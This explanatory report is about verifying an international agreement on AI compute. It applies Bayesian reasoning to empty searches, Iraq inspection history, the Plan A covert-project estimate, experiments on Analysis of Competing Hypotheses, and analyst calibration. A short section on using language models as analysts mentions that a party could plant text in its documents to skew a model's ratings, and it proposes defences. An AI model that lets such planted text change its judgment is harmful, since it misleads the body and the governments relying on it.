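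The likelihood ratio of an empty search is 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search would detect a violation if there were one. If d is 80%, an empty result divides the odds of a violation by five. This assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. If it sometimes does, an empty result is slightly less reassuring, because innocent states produce one less often.

Estimating d is the hard part, because nobody can count the violations that past searches missed. The share of a country that inspectors have covered is a poor substitute, since a state would put a hidden site where it expected them not to look. The body could ask a friendly government to hide servers and see whether the inspectors find them. The result would probably still overstate d, because a government with a real secret would try harder to hide it than one taking part in an exercise.

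A search also has a different d for each size of site. Suppose the 20% consists of a 4% chance of one large hidden site and a 16% chance of a small one, and that the search would find 90% of large sites but only 10% of small ones (invented figures). An empty search cuts the chance of a large site from 4% to about 0.4%, but the chance of a small one only falls from 16% to about 15%, so the total is still nearly 16%. The result should reassure a minister who is worried about large sites, but not one who wants to know whether the country is "clean".

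### Several methods, one precaution

If several search methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss a violation is the product of their individual chances of missing it. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation will all miss it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so together they detect 87.5% of violations. If the same precaution defeats all three, they succeed or fail together, and their combined chance of detection is only 50%.

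The table includes an intermediate case, again starting from a p of 20%. In every row, each method has a d of 50% on its own.

| Chance that one precaution defeats all three methods | Combined detection probability | Chance of a violation after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 3% |
| 25% | 72% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% |

In the middle row, adding more methods with the same weakness could never raise the combined figure above 75%. Spending the money on a method with a different weakness would help more, even if that method were worse on its own.

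The most obvious weakness shared by methods of searching for AI compute is that they work less well on small sites. As the previous section described, smaller sites have fainter outward signs, and they also produce less human evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller site employs fewer people and has a lower public profile, which leaves fewer possible whistleblowers and fewer documents.

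A government can also block two methods at once by refusing to cooperate. Aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, and electricity monitoring needs the help of its utilities. Without both, the body would depend mainly on satellites and human sources. But it would know about the refusal, and could lower its estimate of d before interpreting a search that found nothing.

Searching for more years helps if the chances of discovery are independent from year to year. A site with a 10% chance of being discovered each year has a 65% chance of being discovered within ten years. But a site that goes undiscovered for the first three years may be one that the usual methods don't work on, in which case the next seven years will add little to the chance of finding it.

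### How much AI compute a search could miss

The earlier limit of about 10,000 H100e for satellite detection applies to sites that nobody tries to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively concealed its sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe concealment as under-investigated and their range as very uncertain. They give no detection probability for any size, and "cannot rule out" is compatible with a d of 30% or of 95%. If p is 20%, a search that finds nothing leaves a 15% chance of a violation when d is 30% and a 1% chance when d is 95%.

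The paper's rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster starts from the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch AI could not assign to a named company. It assumes that researchers could trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The limit is not firm, because chips with a known owner could also be in a hidden site. It is also too high to settle the paper's question, since a million H100e would fill ten hidden sites at the top of the paper's size range or a hundred at the bottom.

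Their more useful conclusion is that the body would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, if the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. A search that found nothing would then keep most of its value as evidence, because no new chips could fill the places inspectors had already checked. Without tracking, the body would have to keep repeating the search.

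### The Plan A estimate

The most specific public estimate of what a state could hide comes from a scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario describes Plan A, a course of action that the group recommends but doesn't predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit.

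A supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could keep out of those data centres. Its answer is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal, with 80% confidence. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The United States carries out the plan's policies competently.
- China runs the diversion competently too.
- China starts a year before the deal.
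- The United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of the violation.

Under the last condition, the United States might still have tips, odd customs records and a gap in the chip count, so the range includes diversions that a good analyst would already suspect.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. At that total, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000. Even the lowest figure is twice the size of the largest single site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide, though a covert project could use several sites.

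Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the result as 98.5% of existing chips found and 1.5% missing. That is close to the pessimistic end of the range. His claim that the United States could be confident of finding "at least" 98.5% is too strong, because an 80% interval normally leaves about a 10% chance that the true missing share is above its upper end.

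Experience with export controls gives some reason to think the range is too low. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations accounted for nearly 300,000. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly 3% of the world total of about 20 million, or twice the top of the Plan A range. The comparison is unfair to Plan A because the smugglers had several years and faced much weaker controls than the scenario describes. Still, using the 1.4% figure means assuming that the new controls would work far better than the old ones.

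Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that members of the team that made the estimate had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Readers have mostly disputed what the AI Futures Project infers from the estimate. The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of success, because it would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of its blog replied that China might gain from cheating even if the covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. This is partly an argument for signing the agreement, which China could do without cheating. But if the reader is right that China would have less to lose by cheating, the base rate p should be higher. If d is 80%, raising p from 20% to 50% raises the chance that a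 violation exists after an empty search from 5% to 17%.

Another reader asked why a covert effort would need ten years or more when the open efforts had been about a year from superintelligence before the deal. The project answered that progress depends heavily on compute, and 500,000 H100e is a tiny fraction of 200 million. Alexander likewise estimates that it would take over a decade before a hidden effort could become decisive.

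That answer assumes that algorithms won't improve too quickly. In the online discussion of the scenario, a critic of the AI Futures Project argued that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant thought that both governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders, so if they alone had such a method, each could secretly break the deal. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, but if it failed, a hidden 0.1% could matter a great deal, and a search that had reliably excluded anything above 1% would no longer be enough.

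How much undetected compute a government can tolerate is partly a political question. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that neither number came from a technical expert. If one secret test lay among 100 unexplained tremors, seven random inspections would have had a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have had a 3% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven inspections could have guaranteed finding the test. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

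### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, under a standard safeguards agreement, and found nothing wrong. As late as November 1990, they correctly found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

At the time, inspectors went only to agreed points in declared facilities. Their visits had a high probability of detection (d) for the removal of declared fuel, but a d close to zero for a secret enrichment plant. If the prior probability of a secret programme (p) was 20% and d was 2%, a clean inspection lowered that probability only to 19.7%. Anyone whom the inspections reassured that there was no secret programme was applying the d for fuel removal to a secret plant.

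Timing was also a weakness. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking. The November inspection could show that the fuel was still there, but not that it would remain until the following spring. The Gulf War ended the effort.

American intelligence did little better than the inspectors. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, the list of bombing targets at the start of the war included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, because the UN Security Council had given them far wider powers after Iraq's defeat. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. It admitted enriching uranium only in July 1991, after a defector's information and surprise inspections had made denial very difficult.

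The IAEA then tried to raise its d for undeclared activities. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared, a right the agency invoked in North Korea the next year. The agency also began to use satellite images and intelligence from member states, and to test dust for traces of nuclear material. The additional protocol, which the board approved in 1997, requires states to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

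### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American analysts learned in 1991 that Iraq could hide a major programme from inspectors. Iraq reinforced the lesson by denying until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. By 2002 many officials thought that another search that found nothing would mean very little. In January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, went further and said that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

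UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By the time they left in March 2003, the commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles either, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

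Rumsfeld's argument breaks the basic rule of evidence that an outcome and its opposite cannot both support the same claim. Everyone would have counted the discovery of weapons as evidence that Iraq had them, so finding nothing had to count against that claim, at least a little. For example, a search with a p of 20% and a d of 80% has a 16% chance of finding a violation, which would raise the probability of a violation to 100%, and an 84% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 5%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average to the starting 20%, so if both results raised the probability, the starting figure was too low.

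The mistake is easy to make because an empty search does support a related claim, that anything hidden is hidden well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst in 2002 was 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought it equally likely that Iraq hid them well (a d of 10%) or badly (a d of 90%). After one empty search, he should be 90% sure that any weapons are well hidden, up from 50%. But his confidence that there are weapons should fall from 90% to 82%. If he notices only the first change, he will feel that the search has confirmed his suspicion that Iraq had weapons.

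The same figures show that it wasn't foolish to keep suspecting Iraq after a few empty searches. Someone who believed that Iraq hid its weapons well could reasonably use a low d and change his mind slowly. But it would have been a mistake to grow more suspicious because searches found nothing, or to keep using a d from the 1980s when inspectors could now go almost anywhere without notice.

The presidential commission that examined the Curveball case found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. That demand is almost impossible to meet because no search is certain to find what it is looking for, and Iraq's poor records made it harder. Hans Blix, who by then led the UN inspection commission, told the Security Council in February 2003 that many banned weapons remained unaccounted for, but that one must not conclude from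 this that they existed. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. A verification body will face the same problem with chips that a company scrapped without keeping records.

Signs of a clean-up, unlike an empty search, can legitimately raise suspicion. In his speech to the Security Council, Colin Powell showed satellite images of a munitions depot and said that Iraq had emptied it before inspectors arrived. That claim relied on activity visible in the images, which has its own likelihood ratio. Blix answered that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. If he was right, the ratio was about 1, so the images favoured neither side and the empty bunkers still counted slightly in Iraq's favour.

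The inspectors also went to places that foreign intelligence services had named. Blix said later that they found something in only three cases, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. A search of a named building usually has a much higher d than a search of a country. If a tip has a 50% chance of being right and an inspection has a d of 90%, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. Finding nothing hardly changes the probability that the country has weapons somewhere else, but it should greatly reduce confidence in the source of the tip.

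Analysts can also mistake an increase in their own searching for an increase in violations. In 2002, they saw more activity at suspected chemical-weapons sites and thought production might be rising. The presidential commission found that American satellites had begun photographing the sites more often, which could have explained the increase they saw. A verification body that doubles its imagery of one country should expect more suspicious pictures from it, even if nothing there has changed.

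Staff can avoid Rumsfeld's mistake by writing down, before each search, how likely they will think undeclared compute is if the search finds something and if it finds nothing. If the second figure is higher than their present estimate, they have made an error and can correct it before they have a result to defend. If the two figures are the same, the result won't help them judge whether undeclared compute exists, and they should ask why they are sending inspectors.

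## Structured analytic techniques and their measured accuracy

Writing down the odds before a search is a simple structured analytic technique, a written step-by-step procedure for making an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Intelligence services have many others. After the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, the US Congress passed a law requiring American agencies to use such techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. A verification body's first analysts would probably bring the techniques with them.

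Agencies adopted most structured analytic techniques because they seemed sensible, and rarely tested them. Researchers have since run several experiments on the best-known one, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), and found little sign that it makes judgments more accurate. Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers has improved accuracy more.

### Four techniques and the errors they target

| Technique | What the analysts do | Error it targets |
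|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | List what an assessment takes for granted and ask how each assumption could be wrong | Treating an old assumption as a fact |
| Devil's advocacy | One analyst builds the best case against the prevailing view | Agreement that nobody has challenged |
| Team review | Colleagues who did not write the assessment go through its evidence and reasoning | Mistakes the author no longer notices |
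| ACH | Score each item of evidence against every rival explanation | Confirmation bias |

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents these techniques as ways to deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. The first three can take as little as an hour. For example, an analyst doing a key assumptions check on the Horinger estimate would soon question whether Huawei had filled the halls with its own chips.

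Psychology gives some support to devil's advocacy. According to a report by the US National Academies, people are naturally good at finding reasons for an explanation they favour, but can find reasons against it if required to. Colleagues may still discount the devil's advocate's case because they know he is playing a part. The value of a team review depends on what the reviewers know. The US Army's second opinion on Iraq's aluminium tubes, for instance, reinforced the CIA's error.

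Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports an existing belief, or to give such evidence more weight. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which pairs of Army intelligence analysts predicted which of three routes an enemy would take. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports favoured one of the two most likely routes, three favoured the other, and nine were neutral. The reports should roughly have cancelled out, but the analysts tended to grow more confident. They usually recognised when reports contradicted their prediction, but gave those reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

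### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed ACH to counter this bias and explained the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the information supports it, and stop if it does, without noticing that the same information would support other answers just as well. His work is still widely influential, according to Niemoczynski's *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025).

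Suppose that imagery shows a large windowless building with heavy cooling, and that no declaration lists it. An analyst using ACH would do the following:

1. List the possible explanations, with help from colleagues of different backgrounds. Here they are an undeclared AI site, a cryptocurrency mine, and an ordinary cloud site that the agreement exempts. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. A well-planned deception, for instance, would leave little evidence.
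2. List the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that should be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and rate how consistent it is with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Look down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it ranks first.
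6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would show that events are taking a different course.

Much of this is good advice. Step 6 would have made analysts in 2002 ask how much evidence for Iraq's mobile laboratories would remain if Curveball was lying. Step 3 makes analysts consider innocent explanations for each item of evidence, which they need to do to judge its likelihood ratio.

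The next table shows step 3 for the suspicious building. The ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The percentages are invented and give the chance of seeing each item of evidence if the explanation is true. The usual method does not include them.

| Evidence | Undeclared AI site | Cryptocurrency mine | Ordinary cloud site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady power draw day and night | +2 (90%) | +2 (90%) | +2 (90%) |
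| Long row of backup generators | +1 (80%) | −2 (10%) | +2 (90%) |
| Cooling for unusually dense racks | +2 (90%) | 0 (40%) | −1 (20%) |
| No company has announced the site | +2 (95%) | +1 (60%) | −1 (30%) |
| Sum of the negative ratings | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The analyst removes the first row at step 4 because a steady power draw fits all three explanations. In the usual version of step 5, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. The undeclared AI site comes first with a score of 0, and the other two explanations tie.

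### Where counting departs from Bayes' rule

Suppose that 2% of the buildings that look like this one from above are undeclared AI sites, 18% are cryptocurrency mines and 80% are ordinary cloud sites. Bayes' rule multiplies each base rate by the percentages in that column. If the items are independent, the building has a 22% chance of being an undeclared AI site, a 7% chance of being a mine and a 71% chance of being an ordinary cloud site. ACH's first-ranked explanation, an undeclared AI site, is therefore probably wrong. ACH also ranks the other two explanations equal, although an ordinary cloud site is about ten times as likely as a mine.

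Most of the discrepancy comes from leaving out the base rates. The evidence favours an undeclared AI site over an ordinary cloud site by about 13 to 1, but ordinary sites are 40 times as common. An analyst could add "undeclared AI sites are rare" as a row of the table, since Heuer allows assumptions there, but the row would count at most 2 points against the undeclared AI site, no more than the generators count against the mine.

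The method also does not count evidence in favour of an explanation. An explanation rated +2, +2, +2, +2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1, because the second has the smaller negative rating, even though almost nothing supports it. This rewards vague explanations such as "some other lawful industrial use", which would collect few negative ratings because it makes few predictions that could fail.

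Heuer's idea of trying to disprove explanations came from the philosophy of science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, and no number of white swans can prove it. But "this building is an undeclared AI site" is a claim about a single case. Hardly any piece of evidence could disprove it outright, and supporting evidence can make it much more probable.

The eight steps also include no guidance on how to treat overlapping evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two clues as separate evidence even though one always accompanied the other. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst who listed the suspicious building's heat and electricity use in separate rows would make the same mistake.

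Heuer suggested in his book that analysts might sometimes replace the ratings with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true, as in the brackets above, which would fix some of these problems. With base rates added and overlapping items merged into one row, his table becomes a Bayesian calculation. A verification body that likes the table should use it in this form, which also avoids the word "consistent". Heuer never clearly defined that word, and some analysts take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, while others take it to mean how probable the explanation is given the evidence.

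### What the experiments found

Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". The CIA's primer also calls it highly effective for problems with a lot of data, but cites no evidence.

Cheikes and colleagues ran one of the first proper tests, which they published again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. They gave 24 employees of a research corporation 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. Half had worked as intelligence analysts. The evidence came in four batches, and after each batch the participants divided 100 points among three possible causes. Twelve used ACH and rated each item as they read it, while the other twelve rated all the items at the end.

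The researchers measured confirmation bias as the correlation between how much participants favoured a cause after one batch of evidence and how favourable to that cause they rated the next batch. Both groups showed the bias, with a correlation of 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among participants who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could also be due to chance. ACH may therefore reduce this bias in beginners, but that result comes from only twelve people, seven with ACH and five without. The experiment also couldn't show whose conclusions were more accurate, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

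In 2018, David Mandel, whose group also ran the recent experiments on source grades, and two colleagues tested whether ACH makes analysts more accurate. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, into two groups. One group had just learned ACH and had to use it, while the other learned it only after the experiment. The analysts had to judge how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes, given each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits was in it. If the traits were independent, the correct probabilities under Bayes' rule were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

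The analysts' estimates were off by 21 percentage points on average without ACH and by 26 with it. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but came to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, but neither suggests that ACH helped. The two groups ranked the tribes about equally well.

Dhami et al. (2019) studied the same analysts' working notes. In the group without ACH, 80% arranged the information in a table much like Heuer's, although nobody had told them to. Most of the ACH group ignored Heuer's advice to count only the evidence against each explanation. The experiment therefore compared ACH with a fairly similar method, which makes a large difference less likely. However, the ACH group made less use of the base rates, as the example of the suspicious building suggests.

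Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used evidence of uncertain quality. Their 227 participants, all Canadians with university degrees, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case contained a background check and claims from two informants with Admiralty grades such as A1 or F3. Before seeing any case, participants assigned their own probabilities to the grades and to the words "likely" and "highly likely". The researchers could then calculate what each participant should have concluded from those probabilities.

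Both groups were far too cautious. By their own figures, their conclusions should have been 33 percentage points away from 50% on average, but were only 13 points away. ACH didn't improve this or any other measure. The six cases formed three pairs, identical except that the two explanations were swapped. Answers to paired cases differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, so participants using ACH were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

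The ACH users also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered no better than a coin toss still had about 30% of the influence of a perfectly reliable one. At that rate, three informants of unknown reliability could cancel out one excellent source. The researchers didn't measure how the other group weighted such evidence, so ACH may not be the cause.

In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Whitesmith (2020) tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. She found no significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or on how many were swayed by the order of the evidence. Her sample was 7 people from British intelligence and 39 university staff and students, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024). She calculated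 that a study of this size had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one.

An experiment with 191 law students also found no advantage for ACH. Students with and without it preferred questions that might clear a suspect over questions that might incriminate him, and only about a third of those with ACH reported using the table.

Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. In a study published in 2024, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets used 12 items of evidence to choose between explanations. Only 19% seemed to rely on supporting evidence alone, and 66% weighed the evidence on both sides. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with three of the nine people who followed Heuer's recommendation and relied only on contrary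 evidence.

Reviewers have disagreed about the evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve techniques called it highly credible. Mandel and his colleagues answered that the earlier studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group and rarely measured accuracy. In a later review of six experiments, described in seven articles, Mandel and another researcher found little or no overall benefit and advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel had co-written four of the seven articles, but the three teams that worked without him also found no general benefit.

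### Transparency and dissent

Defenders of structured techniques reply that accuracy isn't the techniques' only purpose. A table of evidence lets colleagues see what the analyst considered and say exactly where they disagree. This matters more to a verification body than to a spy agency, because the states it accuses are among its members and will want to see its reasoning.

Some evidence supports the claim about transparency. The British analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which of the detained man's traits were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' actual value, compared with 0.17 in the other group, so a reader of their tables would have got a fairly good idea of which evidence mattered. A pilot study of American intelligence publications in 2016 also found that those using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible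 outcomes. That could help a minister prepare, but it doesn't show that the analysts chose the right outcome more often.

A table shows an analyst's reasoning transparently only if the conclusion follows from it. In the same British experiment, analysts without ACH who were better at rating the traits also gave more accurate answers, but ACH users who were better at it were hardly more accurate than those who were worse. The ACH users seem to have found the useful evidence and then failed to use it, perhaps because the counting rule discarded half of it. A government reading such a table would see the evidence clearly but could be misled about why the analyst reached the conclusion.

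The argument about dissent is harder to assess, because none of the experiments above measured whether ACH makes people more willing to disagree or helps them settle disagreements. The experiments also didn't test step 1, listing the possible explanations. The researchers supplied the explanations in advance, so an analyst's results didn't depend on thinking of the right one. With a real building, the right explanation may not be on anybody's list. A verification body therefore has good reason to keep the parts of ACH that produce a list of explanations and a record of disagreements, and to drop the counting.

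### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and his colleagues got larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' probabilities mathematically, without involving the analysts. They first changed each analyst's probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst puts an undeclared AI site at 40%, a mine at 30% and an ordinary cloud site at 60%, the total is 130%, so the correction takes 10 percentage points off each, leaving 30%, 20% and 50%.

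Across the 50 British analysts, this correction reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 reduced it to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from adding a second and a third analyst.

These gains look less impressive next to two answers that require no analysis. Giving each of the four tribes 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, slightly lower than the typical analyst's after correction. Ignoring the traits and repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an average error of 9.5 points, almost as low as that of the corrected average of all 50 analysts. The correction also reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing an obvious excess and moving the answers towards the middle.

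Averaging still extracted some real knowledge. The average answers of larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, whereas averaging more random numbers did not improve the ranking.

The body could prevent the excess from arising by using a form on which analysts divide 100 points among the explanations, as the participants did in the Iowa experiment. It should also have at least three analysts write down their figures before they discuss the case, because averaging removes only the errors that they don't share. If each analyst's error has the same typical size and any two errors have a correlation of r, then

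expected squared error of the average = squared error of one analyst × (r + (1 − r)/n)

where n is the number of analysts. With an r of 0.5, three analysts reduce the squared error by a third. A hundred reduce it by only about half, since the rest is common to all of them. If everyone relies on the same wrong figure for chips per megawatt, more analysts won't help.

ACH may make this worse. In another experiment by Mandel's group, people judged probabilities before and after using it. Their average answer was more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap widened as the researchers averaged more people's answers. That would happen if ACH led people to make similar mistakes.

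### Calibration and training

Analysts are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Mandel and Barnes studied calibration in real intelligence work, first in 2014 and later with more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian analysts. The forecasts were well calibrated on the whole but somewhat underconfident. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than their figures implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

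Moving the probabilities further from 50% removed much of this error. For example, squaring the odds turns 75% (3 to 1) into 90% (9 to 1). The right size of the adjustment depends on how underconfident the analysts have been.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found the opposite problem when he tested about 2,000 national security officials, who were strongly overconfident. The two results are compatible because the first came from professional analysts making forecasts in their own field and the second from officials answering a researcher's questions. But a verification body can't assume that another organisation's correction will suit its own staff. Squaring the odds would make overconfident staff less accurate, and warning underconfident staff against overconfidence would make them more underconfident.

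Experience and expertise don't guarantee accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which experts made political forecasts up to five years ahead and often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. After the US National Academy of Sciences called for agencies to track their analysts' accuracy, the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments.

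The tournaments scored forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training in probability judgment improved these scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. Practice and cognitive ability also helped. The improvement from training is modest (an average score of 0.20 would fall to between 0.178 and 0.188), but few interventions this short have such well-tested benefits.

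The body could score its analysts, like its sources and imagery teams, on how well they predict what inspectors will find at declared sites. Before each visit, analysts could give the probability that inspectors will find more than 20,000 chips, or a different type of chip from the one declared. After a few hundred predictions, the body would know who is well calibrated and how to correct those who aren't. The results might not carry over to hidden sites.

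### AI models as analysts

A language model could read every declaration, permit and shipping record that the verification body holds, and give a likelihood ratio for each. The body should score the model and the human analysts on the same inspection questions, and weight the model's answers by their measured accuracy. The body shouldn't rely on tests with famous old cases, because the model may already know the outcomes. If it has read how the Curveball affair ended, its answers can't show whether it would have doubted Curveball in 2002, and telling it to ignore what it knows may not work.

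Future inspections avoid this problem. They would also make it possible to test whether averaging people's and models' estimates beats either alone, which matters more than whether people or models score better. A model that scored slightly worse than the analysts could still improve the average if it made different mistakes.

Running one model a hundred times is closer to asking one analyst a hundred times than to asking a hundred analysts. Different models may also share errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text. The formula above shows that averaging two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the squared error by only 10%. The body would have to measure the correlation between models, and between models and people, instead of counting each as an independent opinion.

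The choice of model would also be politically sensitive. The developers of the strongest models own or rent much of the compute that an agreement would cover, so the body might end up using a company's model to judge whether that company's declaration is complete. A government that disliked the result could fairly question it because of who trained the model. A party could also manipulate the model by putting text in its documents that looks harmless to a human reader but changes how the model rates them. The body could reduce these risks by using models from developers in rival states, running them on its own computers, and having a person check any item the conclusion depends on.

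## Combining unequal sources into one estimate

A verification body has to estimate both the probability that a particular building is an undeclared AI site and the total amount of undeclared compute, with a range. These estimates need different methods, because adding up the suspicious buildings doesn't give the total. If the body knows of ten buildings that each have a 54% chance of containing 10,000 H100e, it should expect about 54,000 H100e in those ten, but it still knows nothing about any buildings it hasn't noticed.

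### One building

Suppose that a large building went up within the past three years and no declaration lists it. Of all such buildings in the country, 1% are undeclared AI sites. (All figures in this example are invented.) The body has four pieces of evidence:

- The permit describes a warehouse, but the owner asked the utility for 20 megawatts.
- Satellite images show a cooling plant big enough for that much heat.
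- Two newspapers have reported a secret data centre there, but both spoke to the same former contractor, so the body counts them once.
- The building is missing from a public database of AI data centres. This is only weak evidence.

| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Permit mismatch | 3 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Cooling plant | 8 | 24 to 99 | 20% |
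| Two news stories with one origin | 4 | 96 to 99 | 49% |
| Absence from the database | 1.2 | 115 to 99 | 54% |

If the body counted the news stories as two independent reports, the odds would be 461 to 99 and the probability 82%.

The cooling plant needs similar care, because any building that uses a lot of power is likely to have one. If the imagery team chose the ratio of 8 without considering the permit, the right figure might be 4, and the result would fall to 37%. The base rate can also cause the plant to be counted twice. If the 1% came from buildings the team had selected for their cooling plants, the starting odds would already include that evidence. Leaving the plant's ratio out of the calculation would then give 13%.

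All four items point towards guilt, perhaps only because the staff began collecting evidence after they became suspicious. They should also list what they looked for and didn't find. If they asked the likely suppliers and none had delivered servers to the address, that finding might have a ratio of 0.5, which would also lower the result to 37%.

The next table changes one input at a time, within a range that reasonable analysts might defend.

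| Input | Value used | Range | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 10% | 86% |
| Permit mismatch | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | 37% | 70% |
| Cooling plant | 8 | 2 to 16 | 23% | 70% |
| News stories | 4 | 1.5 to 8 | 30% | 70% |
| Absence from the database | 1.2 | 1 to 1.9 | 49% | 65% |

The base rate matters most, but only because it is the input people know least about. Halving it gives 37%, the same result as halving any one of the ratios. The table also shows what further work is worth paying for. An engineer who can tell a computer hall's cooling from a cold store's could change the result a great deal, while a more complete database would hardly change it.

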